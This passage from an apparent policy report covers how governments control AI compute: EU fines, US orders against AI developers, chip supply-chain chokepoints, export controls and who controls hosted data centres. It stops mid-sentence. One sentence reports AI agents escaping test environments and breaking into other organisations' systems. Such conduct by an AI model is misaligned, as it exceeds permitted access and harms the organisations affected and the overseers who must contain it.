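The European Union has what the American system lacks, a published law. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that provide them, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The limit on a fine is

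maximum fine = the larger of 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover and €15 million

The percentage is the larger amount for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million, and losing the European market could cost it far more.

The EU's power over American companies comes from the number of European customers they want to keep, not from owning or hosting compute. The EU had only about 5 per cent of the capacity that Pilz and colleagues counted. The Commission could bar a model from Europe, but it could not force a company in California to supply one.

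The Commission also moves slowly. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the act exempts research, which might put these tests outside the Commission's authority. In June the US Commerce Department removed two models from the market in one evening without giving public reasons. European procedure gives companies more warning and more chances to object, but it leaves a dangerous model on sale for longer.

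Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party is in charge in China. It sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards the state's goals. Its policy of military-civil fusion is meant to pass commercial technology such as AI quickly to the armed forces. Segal admits that the companies' interests do not always match the party's, but he considers the stability of the relationship one of China's advantages.

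His essay gives no example of a Chinese AI company that resisted and lost. The best-known case is from finance. In November 2020, shortly after Jack Ma criticised financial regulators, Chinese authorities stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, which he controlled, two days before trading was due to begin. No court delayed their decision. A Chinese developer that refused the army's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, would have little hope of winning in court or arguing its case in the press.

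The Chinese Communist Party can command Chinese companies, but they own only a small share of the world's compute, partly because of American export controls on chips. The party also has less power over compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. It can tell ByteDance how to use chips rented from Oracle, but the US government can tell Oracle to stop renting them out.

### Would more compute have changed the outcome?

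American, European and Chinese authorities own little of the world's compute, but they all have some power over AI companies through laws, contracts and control over who may sell in their markets. So a large private stock of compute does not by itself free a company from its government. The events of 2026 also show that owning chips would have made a difference in some cases but not in others.

Owning its chips would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the order concerned access to two models. Google owns the chips that run Gemini, but it would have had to obey a similar order about that model. The designation under the 2018 law concerns Claude's behaviour, not the hardware it runs on, so a larger stock of chips would not have protected Anthropic from it. A larger stock would not have prevented OpenAI's delay either.

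A company could not easily escape its government's commands by moving abroad. A government that can stop foreigners from using a model can presumably also stop the developer from sending the model's parameters out of the country. Staff and chips would be almost as hard to move.

Hegseth's order to contractors is the exception, because it could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon's and Google's data centres, while a developer with its own chips would have kept operating. That developer would still need new chips and electricity, and many of the companies that supply them also sell to the military. But it would have had months to find a solution or win in court, while a renter might have had only days. Developers that rent their compute are more exposed to their own government than those that own it, because officials can also put pressure on the cloud companies.

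More public compute would have helped the Pentagon less than one might expect, because it already had enough capacity to run Claude through its contractors. It lacked an equally good model on terms it liked. It could have run an open-weight model on its own chips, but that model would have been some months behind the best closed ones. To do without private developers altogether, the Pentagon would have had to train a frontier model itself. Even the most expensive government supercomputers cost less than a tenth as much as xAI's Colossus, and the Pentagon would also have needed researchers who could train the model.

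The US government has also not yet shown that it can decide who gets compute. In June it stopped Anthropic from offering two models, but it did not take away any of the company's chips, which could still run other models. The country score for ownership concentration, which treats all American companies as one owner, is therefore fairly accurate for judging whether the government can stop a model from running. The firm score is still the better guide to who can rent chips and at what price, because the companies decide that themselves. The Defense Production Act might change this, since it lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, but Hegseth only threatened to use the act, and for a different purpose.

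All these American cases involved Anthropic or OpenAI, which own almost none of their compute and have close competitors. The government did not try to exclude Amazon, Google or Microsoft from its supply chain. Many agencies keep their data and software on those companies' clouds, and moving them would probably take much longer than the six months that Hegseth allowed for replacing Claude. A compute owner that the government depends on this heavily might be able to refuse a demand that Anthropic could not. But it also has more government contracts to lose and more data centres subject to American law.

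## How does control of the chip supply shift power between states?

A government can give orders to companies at home, as the US government did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models, but to put pressure on another country it needs control over something that country cannot easily get elsewhere. AI chips suit this purpose because several steps in making them depend on one or two suppliers. The United States has kept many chips from China, and China has restricted minerals that chipmakers need.

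### How a network gives a state power over others

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how governments can turn networks of trade and communication into weapons. Their argument has four steps.

1. Companies build a network to save money, and most of them connect through a few hubs. A hub attracts new members because it already has so many.
2. Most hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States, so a few governments have legal authority over them.
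3. A government also needs suitable laws and agencies before it can make use of a hub.
4. It can then cut others off from the hub (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can observe every inmate).

Banks set up SWIFT in the 1970s to send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without it could hardly make international payments. When the US and European governments agreed, they could exclude a country's banks and obtain SWIFT payment records. The internet gave the United States only the power to observe. Its agencies collected huge amounts of data from American technology and telecoms companies, but no American law or agency could make those companies cut off other countries.

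Hirschman compared what two trading partners would lose if they stopped trading. Farrell and Newman add that a state can hurt a country through a third party. Under American pressure, for example, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China. US law also covers many foreign-made chips, because their makers use American software and equipment.

### Who holds each step of the supply chain?

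Chipmaking starts with refined materials such as silicon, gallium and tungsten. A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on a silicon wafer, and a factory turns the wafer into logic chips, which do the calculations. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic chips from sitting idle. Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory chips into one processor. Cloud companies then install the processors and rent them to developers.

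Akimitsu scores the steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index.

| Step | Who holds it | Index | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China, 99 per cent | 9,804 | Country |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90 per cent | 8,100 | Country |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML (Netherlands), 100 per cent | about 10,000 | Firm |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | Taiwan, 92 per cent | at least 8,464 | Country |
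| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 4,174 | Firm |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), 90 per cent | 8,100 | Firm |
| Supply of AI processors | Nvidia (US), 86 per cent | at least 7,396 | Firm |
| Cloud | Three largest companies, 63 per cent | 1,410 | Firm |
| Use of AI models | Largest developer, 19 per cent | about 1,150 | Firm |

Akimitsu gives no index for fabrication or processors, so the table uses the square of the leading share, which is the lowest possible score.

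The chip supply chain is least concentrated near the user, where competition authorities pay most attention, and much more concentrated among suppliers of equipment and refined materials. An American merger review cannot create a competitor to ASML or break up Chinese refining. Governments that want to change these markets have to turn to export controls, subsidies or new suppliers.

No single country controls the whole chip supply chain. To keep advanced chips from China, the United States needs the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate, or at least comply. Farrell and Newman, following the political scientist Daniel Drezner, think the most plausible way for the United States to lose this kind of power is for its allies to defect.

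### How reliable are the concentration figures?

Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers that the sources do not name, but this makes little difference to the high scores. If one unnamed company did all the packaging that TSMC does not do, the index would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200. The mineral production figures come from the US Geological Survey, while the memory and packaging figures are estimates by market-research firms.

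The figure for processors probably overstates Nvidia's share of installed compute. Google's own TPUs made up nearly a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so Nvidia cannot have supplied much more than 80 per cent. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 per cent of its traffic in July 2026, but that share is unlikely to hold for AI use in general.

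A bigger problem is that Akimitsu counts firms at one end of the chain and countries at the other. Counted by country, ownership of AI compute scores at least 5,000, and memory would score about 6,600, since two of its three suppliers are South Korean. Gallium is less than twice as concentrated as compute by this count, whereas on Akimitsu's scale it is about seven times as concentrated as cloud computing. Copper refining, at 2,584, is less concentrated than either compute or memory. Concentration still tends to be highest near the source, but it falls much less along the chain.

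The index also does not show where shortages will occur. Packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, although lithography scores higher on the index than either. ASML had no competitor, but its customers had enough lithography machines.

Counting more steps in the supply chain also identifies more countries that have something others need. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) includes gas turbines, older types of chip and telecoms equipment, and compares China with the United States and its allies as a group.

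### Why losing an input can matter more than its price

With gallium, as Akimitsu's cost formula showed, the danger is a cut-off and not a higher price. If each chip needs a fixed amount of every input and nothing can replace any of them, then

chips produced = the smallest value of (supply of an input ÷ amount needed per chip)

Suppose a manufacturer has enough wafers for 1 million chips and enough memory for 800,000, but only enough gallium for 100,000. It can make only 100,000 chips. The extra wafers and memory can't make up for the missing gallium, even if that gallium would have cost very little.

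Buyers need so little gallium that its price hardly matters to them, and this also makes it cheap to stockpile. The world produced only about 909 tonnes in 2025. Advanced memory is expensive and soon out of date, so a chipmaker would find it much harder to store several years' supply. Memory and processors also make up a large part of the cost of an AI server, so their suppliers can do harm by raising prices as well as by refusing to sell.

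### What American export controls have done

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, and the US government later restricted several of those too.

The controls cost Nvidia little revenue overall because other customers wanted its chips. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, it sold none of its China-only H20s to Chinese customers. Its H20 sales fell by $4 billion, but its total sales of data-centre chips fell by only 1 per cent, to $33.8 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. An embargo costs the seller little while demand exceeds supply. If chips became plentiful, Nvidia would have more reason to resist the controls.

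In December 2025 the US government decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so three million would have roughly quadrupled the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. A US licensing decision can therefore add more to China's computing power than several years of domestic chip production.

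Chinese companies' share of the world's compute fell during 2025, to just over 5 per cent. US export controls are probably the main reason, but Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying some chips that Washington allowed.

### The rules since November 2026

Until recently a Chinese company could avoid the controls by renting American chips in another country. The Commerce Department released a rule in mid-November 2026 to stop this, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm's summary in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these main changes:

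- Advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale.
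- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

Morrison Foerster writes that the rule took effect on 19 November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay, which would last until mid-February 2027, so data centres with Chinese customers may not need the new licences yet.

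The rule uses both of the powers that Farrell and Newman describe. US officials can cut off a customer by refusing a licence, and they can see from the reports where chips are going. The US government gains power over Malaysia this way, but American cloud companies also gain an advantage over local ones. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence to import the same chips that Microsoft could bring into Malaysia without one.

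### How far behind is Huawei?

Huawei is China's largest developer of AI chips, and its site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye estimate that the site has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, 2026).

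They counted the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the chips could use. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed them which buildings were running. From Huawei's estimated chip sales, they worked out that these buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100:

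105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

The older chips bring the total to about 81,000, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is correct, Horinger has between 3 and 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

The site had 170 megawatts of power for its chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 kilowatts in OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. China has plenty of electricity, so it can partly make up for less efficient chips by using more power, but it also needs far more chips.

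Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger data centre will have a computing capacity of 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, Horinger would have about 3 per cent of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

One site is weak evidence about a whole country, since China could spread its chips over many smaller data centres. Production figures are better evidence. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

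A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is a large part of why Huawei produces less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would make its total output 99 times as large. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would rise elevenfold but still be only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The projected gap is wider than the present one, perhaps because Huawei can still use foreign memory that it stockpiled before the United States restricted its export in December 2024.

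Chinese developers have begun to use Huawei's chips for important work. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that the newer Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. There is less evidence that developers train models on Huawei's chips. News outlets have widely reported that DeepSeek does, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it in its technical reports, according to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*. Among the notable laboratories in that study, only Zhipu AI had disclosed training on Ascend chips.

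Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, China can already train large models without Nvidia. But 50,000 chips as fast as Huawei's 910C would have the computing power of only about 38,000 Nvidia H100s, so China could not yet train models on the scale of the largest American developers.

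### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

Some critics think the controls will eventually make China stronger. Farrell and Newman report that China seems to have rethought its dependence on foreign chips after the United States cut the telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) describe the general mechanism, in which a shortage leads a country to invest and new capacity follows after a delay. By August 2025, a Huawei executive was saying that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions.

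John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution expects Chinese developers who have learned to manage with few chips to have both efficient algorithms and plenty of compute once China makes its own advanced chips. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would tax imports of AI chips and companies would sell the ones they have, but both are trying to get more.

This reply shows that compute is worth having, but not that the controls will leave China worse off in 2035 than it would have been without them. To judge that, it helps to separate controls on chips from controls on the equipment and memory needed to make them. Chip controls give Huawei customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia, while equipment and memory controls limit how many chips Huawei can produce.

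At present, China's limited chip production matters more than its protected market. Huawei postponed its plan to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A company that already sells everything it makes gains little from more customers. If China learned to make advanced lithography machines and memory, the protected market would become much more valuable and the critics' argument much stronger.

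Other countries, such as Malaysia or Brazil, might want to respond to the new American rule by buying Chinese chips, but Huawei has few to sell. By Hirschman's test, this shortage leaves them more dependent on the United States.

Smuggling weakens the controls considerably. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025, smuggling had given Chinese companies about two-thirds more compute than they had obtained openly, but their total compute was still less than a tenth of the world's.

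China's access may now be getting worse. Chinese developers have relied on smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the output of American models, which they use to train their own. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and American developers moved against all three in November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. At the growth rates assumed earlier for the lag between leader and follower, nine months is about a sixfold gap in compute. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and the new rule is too recent to have had much effect.

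### China's hold on minerals

China has its own chokepoint in the supply of gallium and germanium. It required export licences for both in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024. Gallium then became much more expensive outside China.

The ban on exports to the United States did not noticeably slow the growth of compute. The world's stock tripled in 2025, partly because the ban did not cover Taiwan, where most AI chips are made. A ban that included Taiwan would be a much harder test of whether that growth could continue.

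China's strong position in gallium production comes from its processing plants rather than its mineral deposits. Gallium occurs in tiny amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and producers can extract it while refining the ore into alumina. Western companies produce about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in the ore. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times as much gallium as the world now produces. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan once made gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. A new producer would risk being undercut too, so Akimitsu suggests that governments guarantee purchases or a minimum price.

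How long a cut-off does damage depends on how quickly the victim can replace the supply:

months of lost production = months needed to build a replacement − months of stock

If a replacement for gallium took 24 months and chipmakers had a 6-month stock, they would lose 18 months of production, while a 24-month stock would prevent any loss. Rare earths and tungsten are harder to replace. Magnets without rare earths have about a tenth of the strength of the best ones, and the available substitutes for tungsten only reduce how much manufacturers need.

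A complete Chinese mineral ban would do damage sooner than a complete chip embargo. The ban could stop chip factories once their stocks ran out, perhaps within months, while the embargo would leave China with all the compute it already has. But other countries could probably replace Chinese gallium within a few years, and China is far less likely to replace ASML's machines in that time. China's threat is therefore most useful for deterring sudden American moves, and each use of it gives other countries a reason to build their own supply.

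### Is compute like oil?

IAPS compares compute with oil because both are scarce, concentrated, controllable and valuable to armies and economies. Its main historical example is the Second World War, when the Allies had much better access to oil than Germany and Japan, and the United States cut off Japan's supply in 1941.

Compute is a better weapon than oil in one respect, because its supply is more concentrated. Farrell and Newman give oil as an example of a market that is hard to weaponise, because it has many sellers and no single point of control. The OPEC countries together supply 32 to 40 per cent of the world's crude oil, while TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of leading-edge logic chips.

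But a country uses oil up, whereas it can use a chip for years. An army without oil stops when its reserves run out. A country that can get no more chips keeps what it has, and loses ground as others add more:

share after t years = starting share ÷ Gᵗ

The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country with 10 per cent of the world's compute and no new supply would have 3 per cent after one year and less than 1 per cent after two. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, it would have 4 per cent and then 1.6 per cent. China's share would fall more slowly because China makes some of its own chips. A chip embargo can keep a country away from the frontier, but it cannot stop the country from running the models it already has.

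A country without a chip industry can build one if it has enough money, skill and time, but a country without oil deposits cannot create them. In this respect compute is more like steel, which IAPS also uses as a comparison. The target of a chip embargo could eventually build its own industry, an option Japan did not have for oil in 1941. Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies to get oil, but an army that captured TSMC's factories would still need parts, materials and maintenance from ASML and other foreign companies. It could therefore deny the chips to others more easily than it could produce them for itself.

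A seller can do little to take back chips that are in a foreign customer's own data centre, just as it cannot take back oil it has delivered. But a cloud company can disconnect a foreign customer who rents chips. A government that wants lasting influence over foreign users therefore has a reason to prefer that its companies rent out compute instead of selling chips.

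## What does a country gain by hosting compute, or lose by renting it?

A country that cannot make AI chips can rent compute from data centres abroad or try to attract data centres of its own. Many governments now want to host data centres, partly because they expect hosting to give them influence over AI. A host government can inspect a data centre, fine its operator or cut off its electricity without asking a foreign court. But the company that runs the servers is usually also subject to another government's authority.

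### Which countries could impose rules on AI?

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) examines where a host country could use this power. For example, a government might require an audit of a model's code and data before a local data centre trains it. This works only if the country has chips that developers want to use.

The researchers counted cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres that customers can choose between when renting. In October 2023 they checked the websites of six providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and noted which of five types of Nvidia chip each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered AI chips, and 49 of the 101 were in the United States and China.

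| Group | Countries | Best chips on offer | What the host could try to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17, including the US, China, Japan and India | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023) | Training and use of models |
| Compute South | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia and Switzerland | V100 (2017) | Use of finished models |
| Compute Desert | All others | None | Neither |

China had more AI regions than the United States, 27 to 22, but most of China's offered only the V100. Just nine regions in the world had the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

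The census shows which chips a region offers but not how many, so a region with 50 chips counts the same as one with 50,000. It also leaves out Google's TPUs and private clusters. To fill some of these gaps, Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten people from policy, research and cloud companies. None would give chip numbers, but they generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of each type.

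The interviewees also helped explain the pattern. Export controls kept the newest chips out of China, but not out of Brazil or Switzerland. Developers in other countries could usually send their training work to the United States without losing much speed, so cloud companies built their largest clusters there. Distance matters more for running a model, because a voice assistant, for example, responds slowly if its server is far away. Older chips that are still good enough for running models had therefore spread more widely.

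This weakens the case for hosting training. If Sweden demanded an audit that a developer disliked, the developer could train its model in another country and still sell it in Sweden. A country that hosts only inference may have more leverage over the developer, since moving the servers abroad could make the service worse for local users. But that leverage depends on having users the developer wants to keep, and a government can regulate sales to those users without hosting anything.

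### How the map has changed

The same researchers repeated the census in 2025 and added three European providers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training.

| AI-capable cloud regions | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 26 |
| China | 27 | 22 |
| European Union | 11 | 27 |
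| World | 101 | 132 |

The combined share of the United States and China fell from 49 to 36 per cent. Part of Europe's rise probably comes from the added providers, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. Brazil was the only host country in South America in 2025, though Argentina, Chile and Peru had also offered V100s in 2023. South Africa was the only host country in Africa in 2025.

About 72 per cent of compute is in the United States, but AI-capable regions have spread more widely. The OECD now runs an automated version of the census that queries providers' systems directly, but it still cannot show how many chips each location has.

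*AI Compute Sovereignty*, the paper behind the second census, also covers who owns the data centres. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries host AI data centres run by their own companies. The census leaves out small local providers, so a few more countries might qualify.

### Whose law reaches a server abroad?

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, name three laws through which a cloud company's home government may reach data abroad:

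- The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data that a US company holds, wherever the server is.
- Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications with the help of US companies.
- China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work, and scholars think it has a comparable reach.

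These laws let a government read data but not stop a service. The US government can stop one with sanctions, which forbid American companies from serving the people or organisations it lists. Export controls can have a similar effect, as they did for Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

Richardson and colleagues estimated how much of the world's compute American law might reach. They took a figure of 54 per cent for the share located in the United States, and added the part of the remainder that US companies operate:

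0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The 76 per cent figure is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for compute, data on China is poor, and projects with 36 per cent of the investment had no identified operator. Epoch AI's ownership data gives a similar result, with eight American companies alone owning about 79 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A host government can object to a demand for data or forbid the company to hand it over. If it forbids disclosure, the company must break one country's law or the other's. Richardson and colleagues expect governments to settle many such conflicts by negotiation, which favours countries that have something else the United States wants.

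Hosts have some choice of whose law they accept. In the 2025 study, Lehdonvirta and colleagues used their 2023 data to examine why some countries had mostly American data centres and others mostly Chinese ones. Countries that imported more from the United States tended to have American data centres, while those with a history of military disputes with either power tended to avoid its companies. Taiwan, for example, imports much more from China than from the United States but hosted only American cloud providers.

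The effects were moderate. If a data centre was equally likely to be American or Chinese, a typical shift in imports towards the United States (one standard deviation) raised the chance that it was American from 50 to about 59 per cent. The researchers conclude that host countries' own choices, together with trade, explain the pattern better than pressure from Washington or Beijing.

This choice is worth less for AI than for ordinary cloud services, because Huawei cannot meet even Chinese demand for AI chips. It is also hard to reverse once a government has moved its software and data onto one company's systems.

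### How the ICC prosecutor lost his email account

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The penalties for an American company that serves a sanctioned person are fines and, for criminal violations, up to 20 years in prison, according to the Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

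Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". It added that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Brad Smith, the company's president, repeated this in June, but the dispute over who had disconnected Khan continued, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

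Microsoft's wording leaves unclear whether the company or the court closed the account. Either way, the US government's decision to impose sanctions was decisive, because without them neither would have had a reason to close it.

By the end of 2025 the United States had imposed sanctions on 11 officials of the International Criminal Court. The court kept working, but the prosecutor's office slowed down for some months while staff and suppliers tried to work out what the sanctions allowed. The court relied on American companies for email and for the software, from firms in Chicago and Boston, that it used to store and analyse evidence. It began making backups in case Microsoft had to stop serving it. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that sanctions on the whole court would "bring things to a halt".

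In October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a company owned by the German government, but it was still using Microsoft products in 2026. The Dutch government has been asking the court's suppliers not to go further than the sanctions require. As the court's host, it can try to persuade these companies, but it cannot exempt them from American law.

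### Why Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired a law firm to investigate, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

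Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records and did not open the customer's files. Microsoft made the decision while under pressure from journalists, employees and shareholders, and there is no sign that the US government asked for it. The company continued to provide the Israeli defence ministry with other services, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

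The withdrawal probably did the unit little harm. Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks after the article appeared. The unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and it planned to transfer them to Amazon, according to *Guardian* reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

When a company cuts off a customer under its own terms, the customer can go to a competitor. US sanctions bind every American supplier, so Khan could not have solved his problem by moving to Google. For a public body that rents compute, an order from the provider's government is therefore more dangerous than a dispute with the provider.

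The Netherlands hosted the court in one case and the servers in the other, but the Dutch government made neither decision.

### Can Europe build its way out?

Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, according to Fortune. A lawsuit might help against an order with a weak legal basis, but the company would probably have to obey while the case continued.

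American companies also sell "sovereign" cloud packages, which keep data in the customer's country or give local staff more control. Stanford HAI, a research institute, surveyed these packages and found that they often only change the form of a customer's dependence. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of sovereignty and would in effect keep non-European providers from running cloud services for sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press.

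The EU also wants more compute of its own. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported. That is roughly what the single Stargate site at Abilene will cost. When the Commission announced the programme in February 2025, it spoke of around 100,000 advanced chips per site. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, then

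7 × 100,000 × 2.5 = 1.75 million H100-equivalents

This is about 4 per cent of the world's compute in mid-2026, and the share will be much smaller by the time all seven sites are running. The gigafactories could serve European researchers, public services and a few developers, but they would not make Europe a rival to the United States.

The European Commission plans its AI gigafactories as partnerships between public bodies and companies. Most of the chips will probably be American designs, since no European company makes comparable ones. If the US government stopped further chip sales, a European operator could keep the sites running, though the chips would age. If an American cloud company ran the sites, the US government could exert control over them through that company. The choice of operator will therefore affect Europe's independence more than the choice of location.

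### Who controls the Gulf campuses?

In October 2023 the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions from the six providers in the census, and none of those regions offered AI chips. It is now one of the largest spenders on "sovereign AI" projects. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks 185 such projects. The Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, although these totals include announced funding as well as money already spent.

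About half of the infrastructure and model projects in the index disclose an American partner, and Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. In Abu Dhabi, for example, a government department owns the Sovereign AI Cloud, which has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Oracle operates it. The cloud is meant to keep government data inside the emirate, but the US CLOUD Act covers data held by an American company, wherever the data is stored.

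Stargate UAE, a much larger campus in Abu Dhabi, follows a similar pattern. Under a plan announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build a 1-gigawatt cluster with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. If the cluster were as efficient as OpenAI's data centres were in 2025, it would provide about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of the world's compute in mid-2026.

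| Project | Owner | Chips | Operator | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Public-private partnerships | Probably American designs | Not yet settled | The operator and the host state, and the US if the operator is American |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Abu Dhabi government | Nvidia | Oracle | Abu Dhabi, Oracle, and the US through Oracle |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | Nvidia | OpenAI and Oracle | The Emirates, the operators, and the US through them |
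| 1HealthAI, Spain (in development) | Public bodies | Not disclosed | CESGA, a public computing centre | CESGA and the Spanish authorities |
| African Compute Initiative (in development) | University of Cape Town | Not disclosed | The university | The university and the South African authorities |

The Emirates could shut down either Gulf site by cutting off its power, but this would also deprive their own government and companies of the compute. The US government could order Oracle to stop serving a customer there, and it can refuse licences for the next chips. The United States would lose some Gulf investment and goodwill by doing so, and its companies would lose a small share of their capacity. By Hirschman's test, the Emirates depend more on the United States than the United States does on them.

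Hosting also has drawbacks. Some data centres draw over 200 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized city, according to ORF Middle East (2026). They can also become military targets, and Clancy and Naugle point to Iran's use of drones against data centres. A country that rents compute from abroad does not bear this risk on its own territory.

### What smaller states can do with public compute

Most countries cannot afford a gigafactory. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77 per cent of the capacity in data centres that rent out space, and low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent, according to the World Bank. The bank points out that compute is easy to trade across borders, and advises governments to compare the costs and benefits before they promote data centres at home. Renting is the sensible choice for many countries because it gives them newer chips without the cost of building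 and powering a site.

A smaller state can still reduce what it would lose in a cut-off. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries should pool enough compute to make their dependence reversible, without trying to match the United States or China. A foreign provider can ignore a government's rules more easily if the government has no alternative.

Such a fallback makes financial sense if

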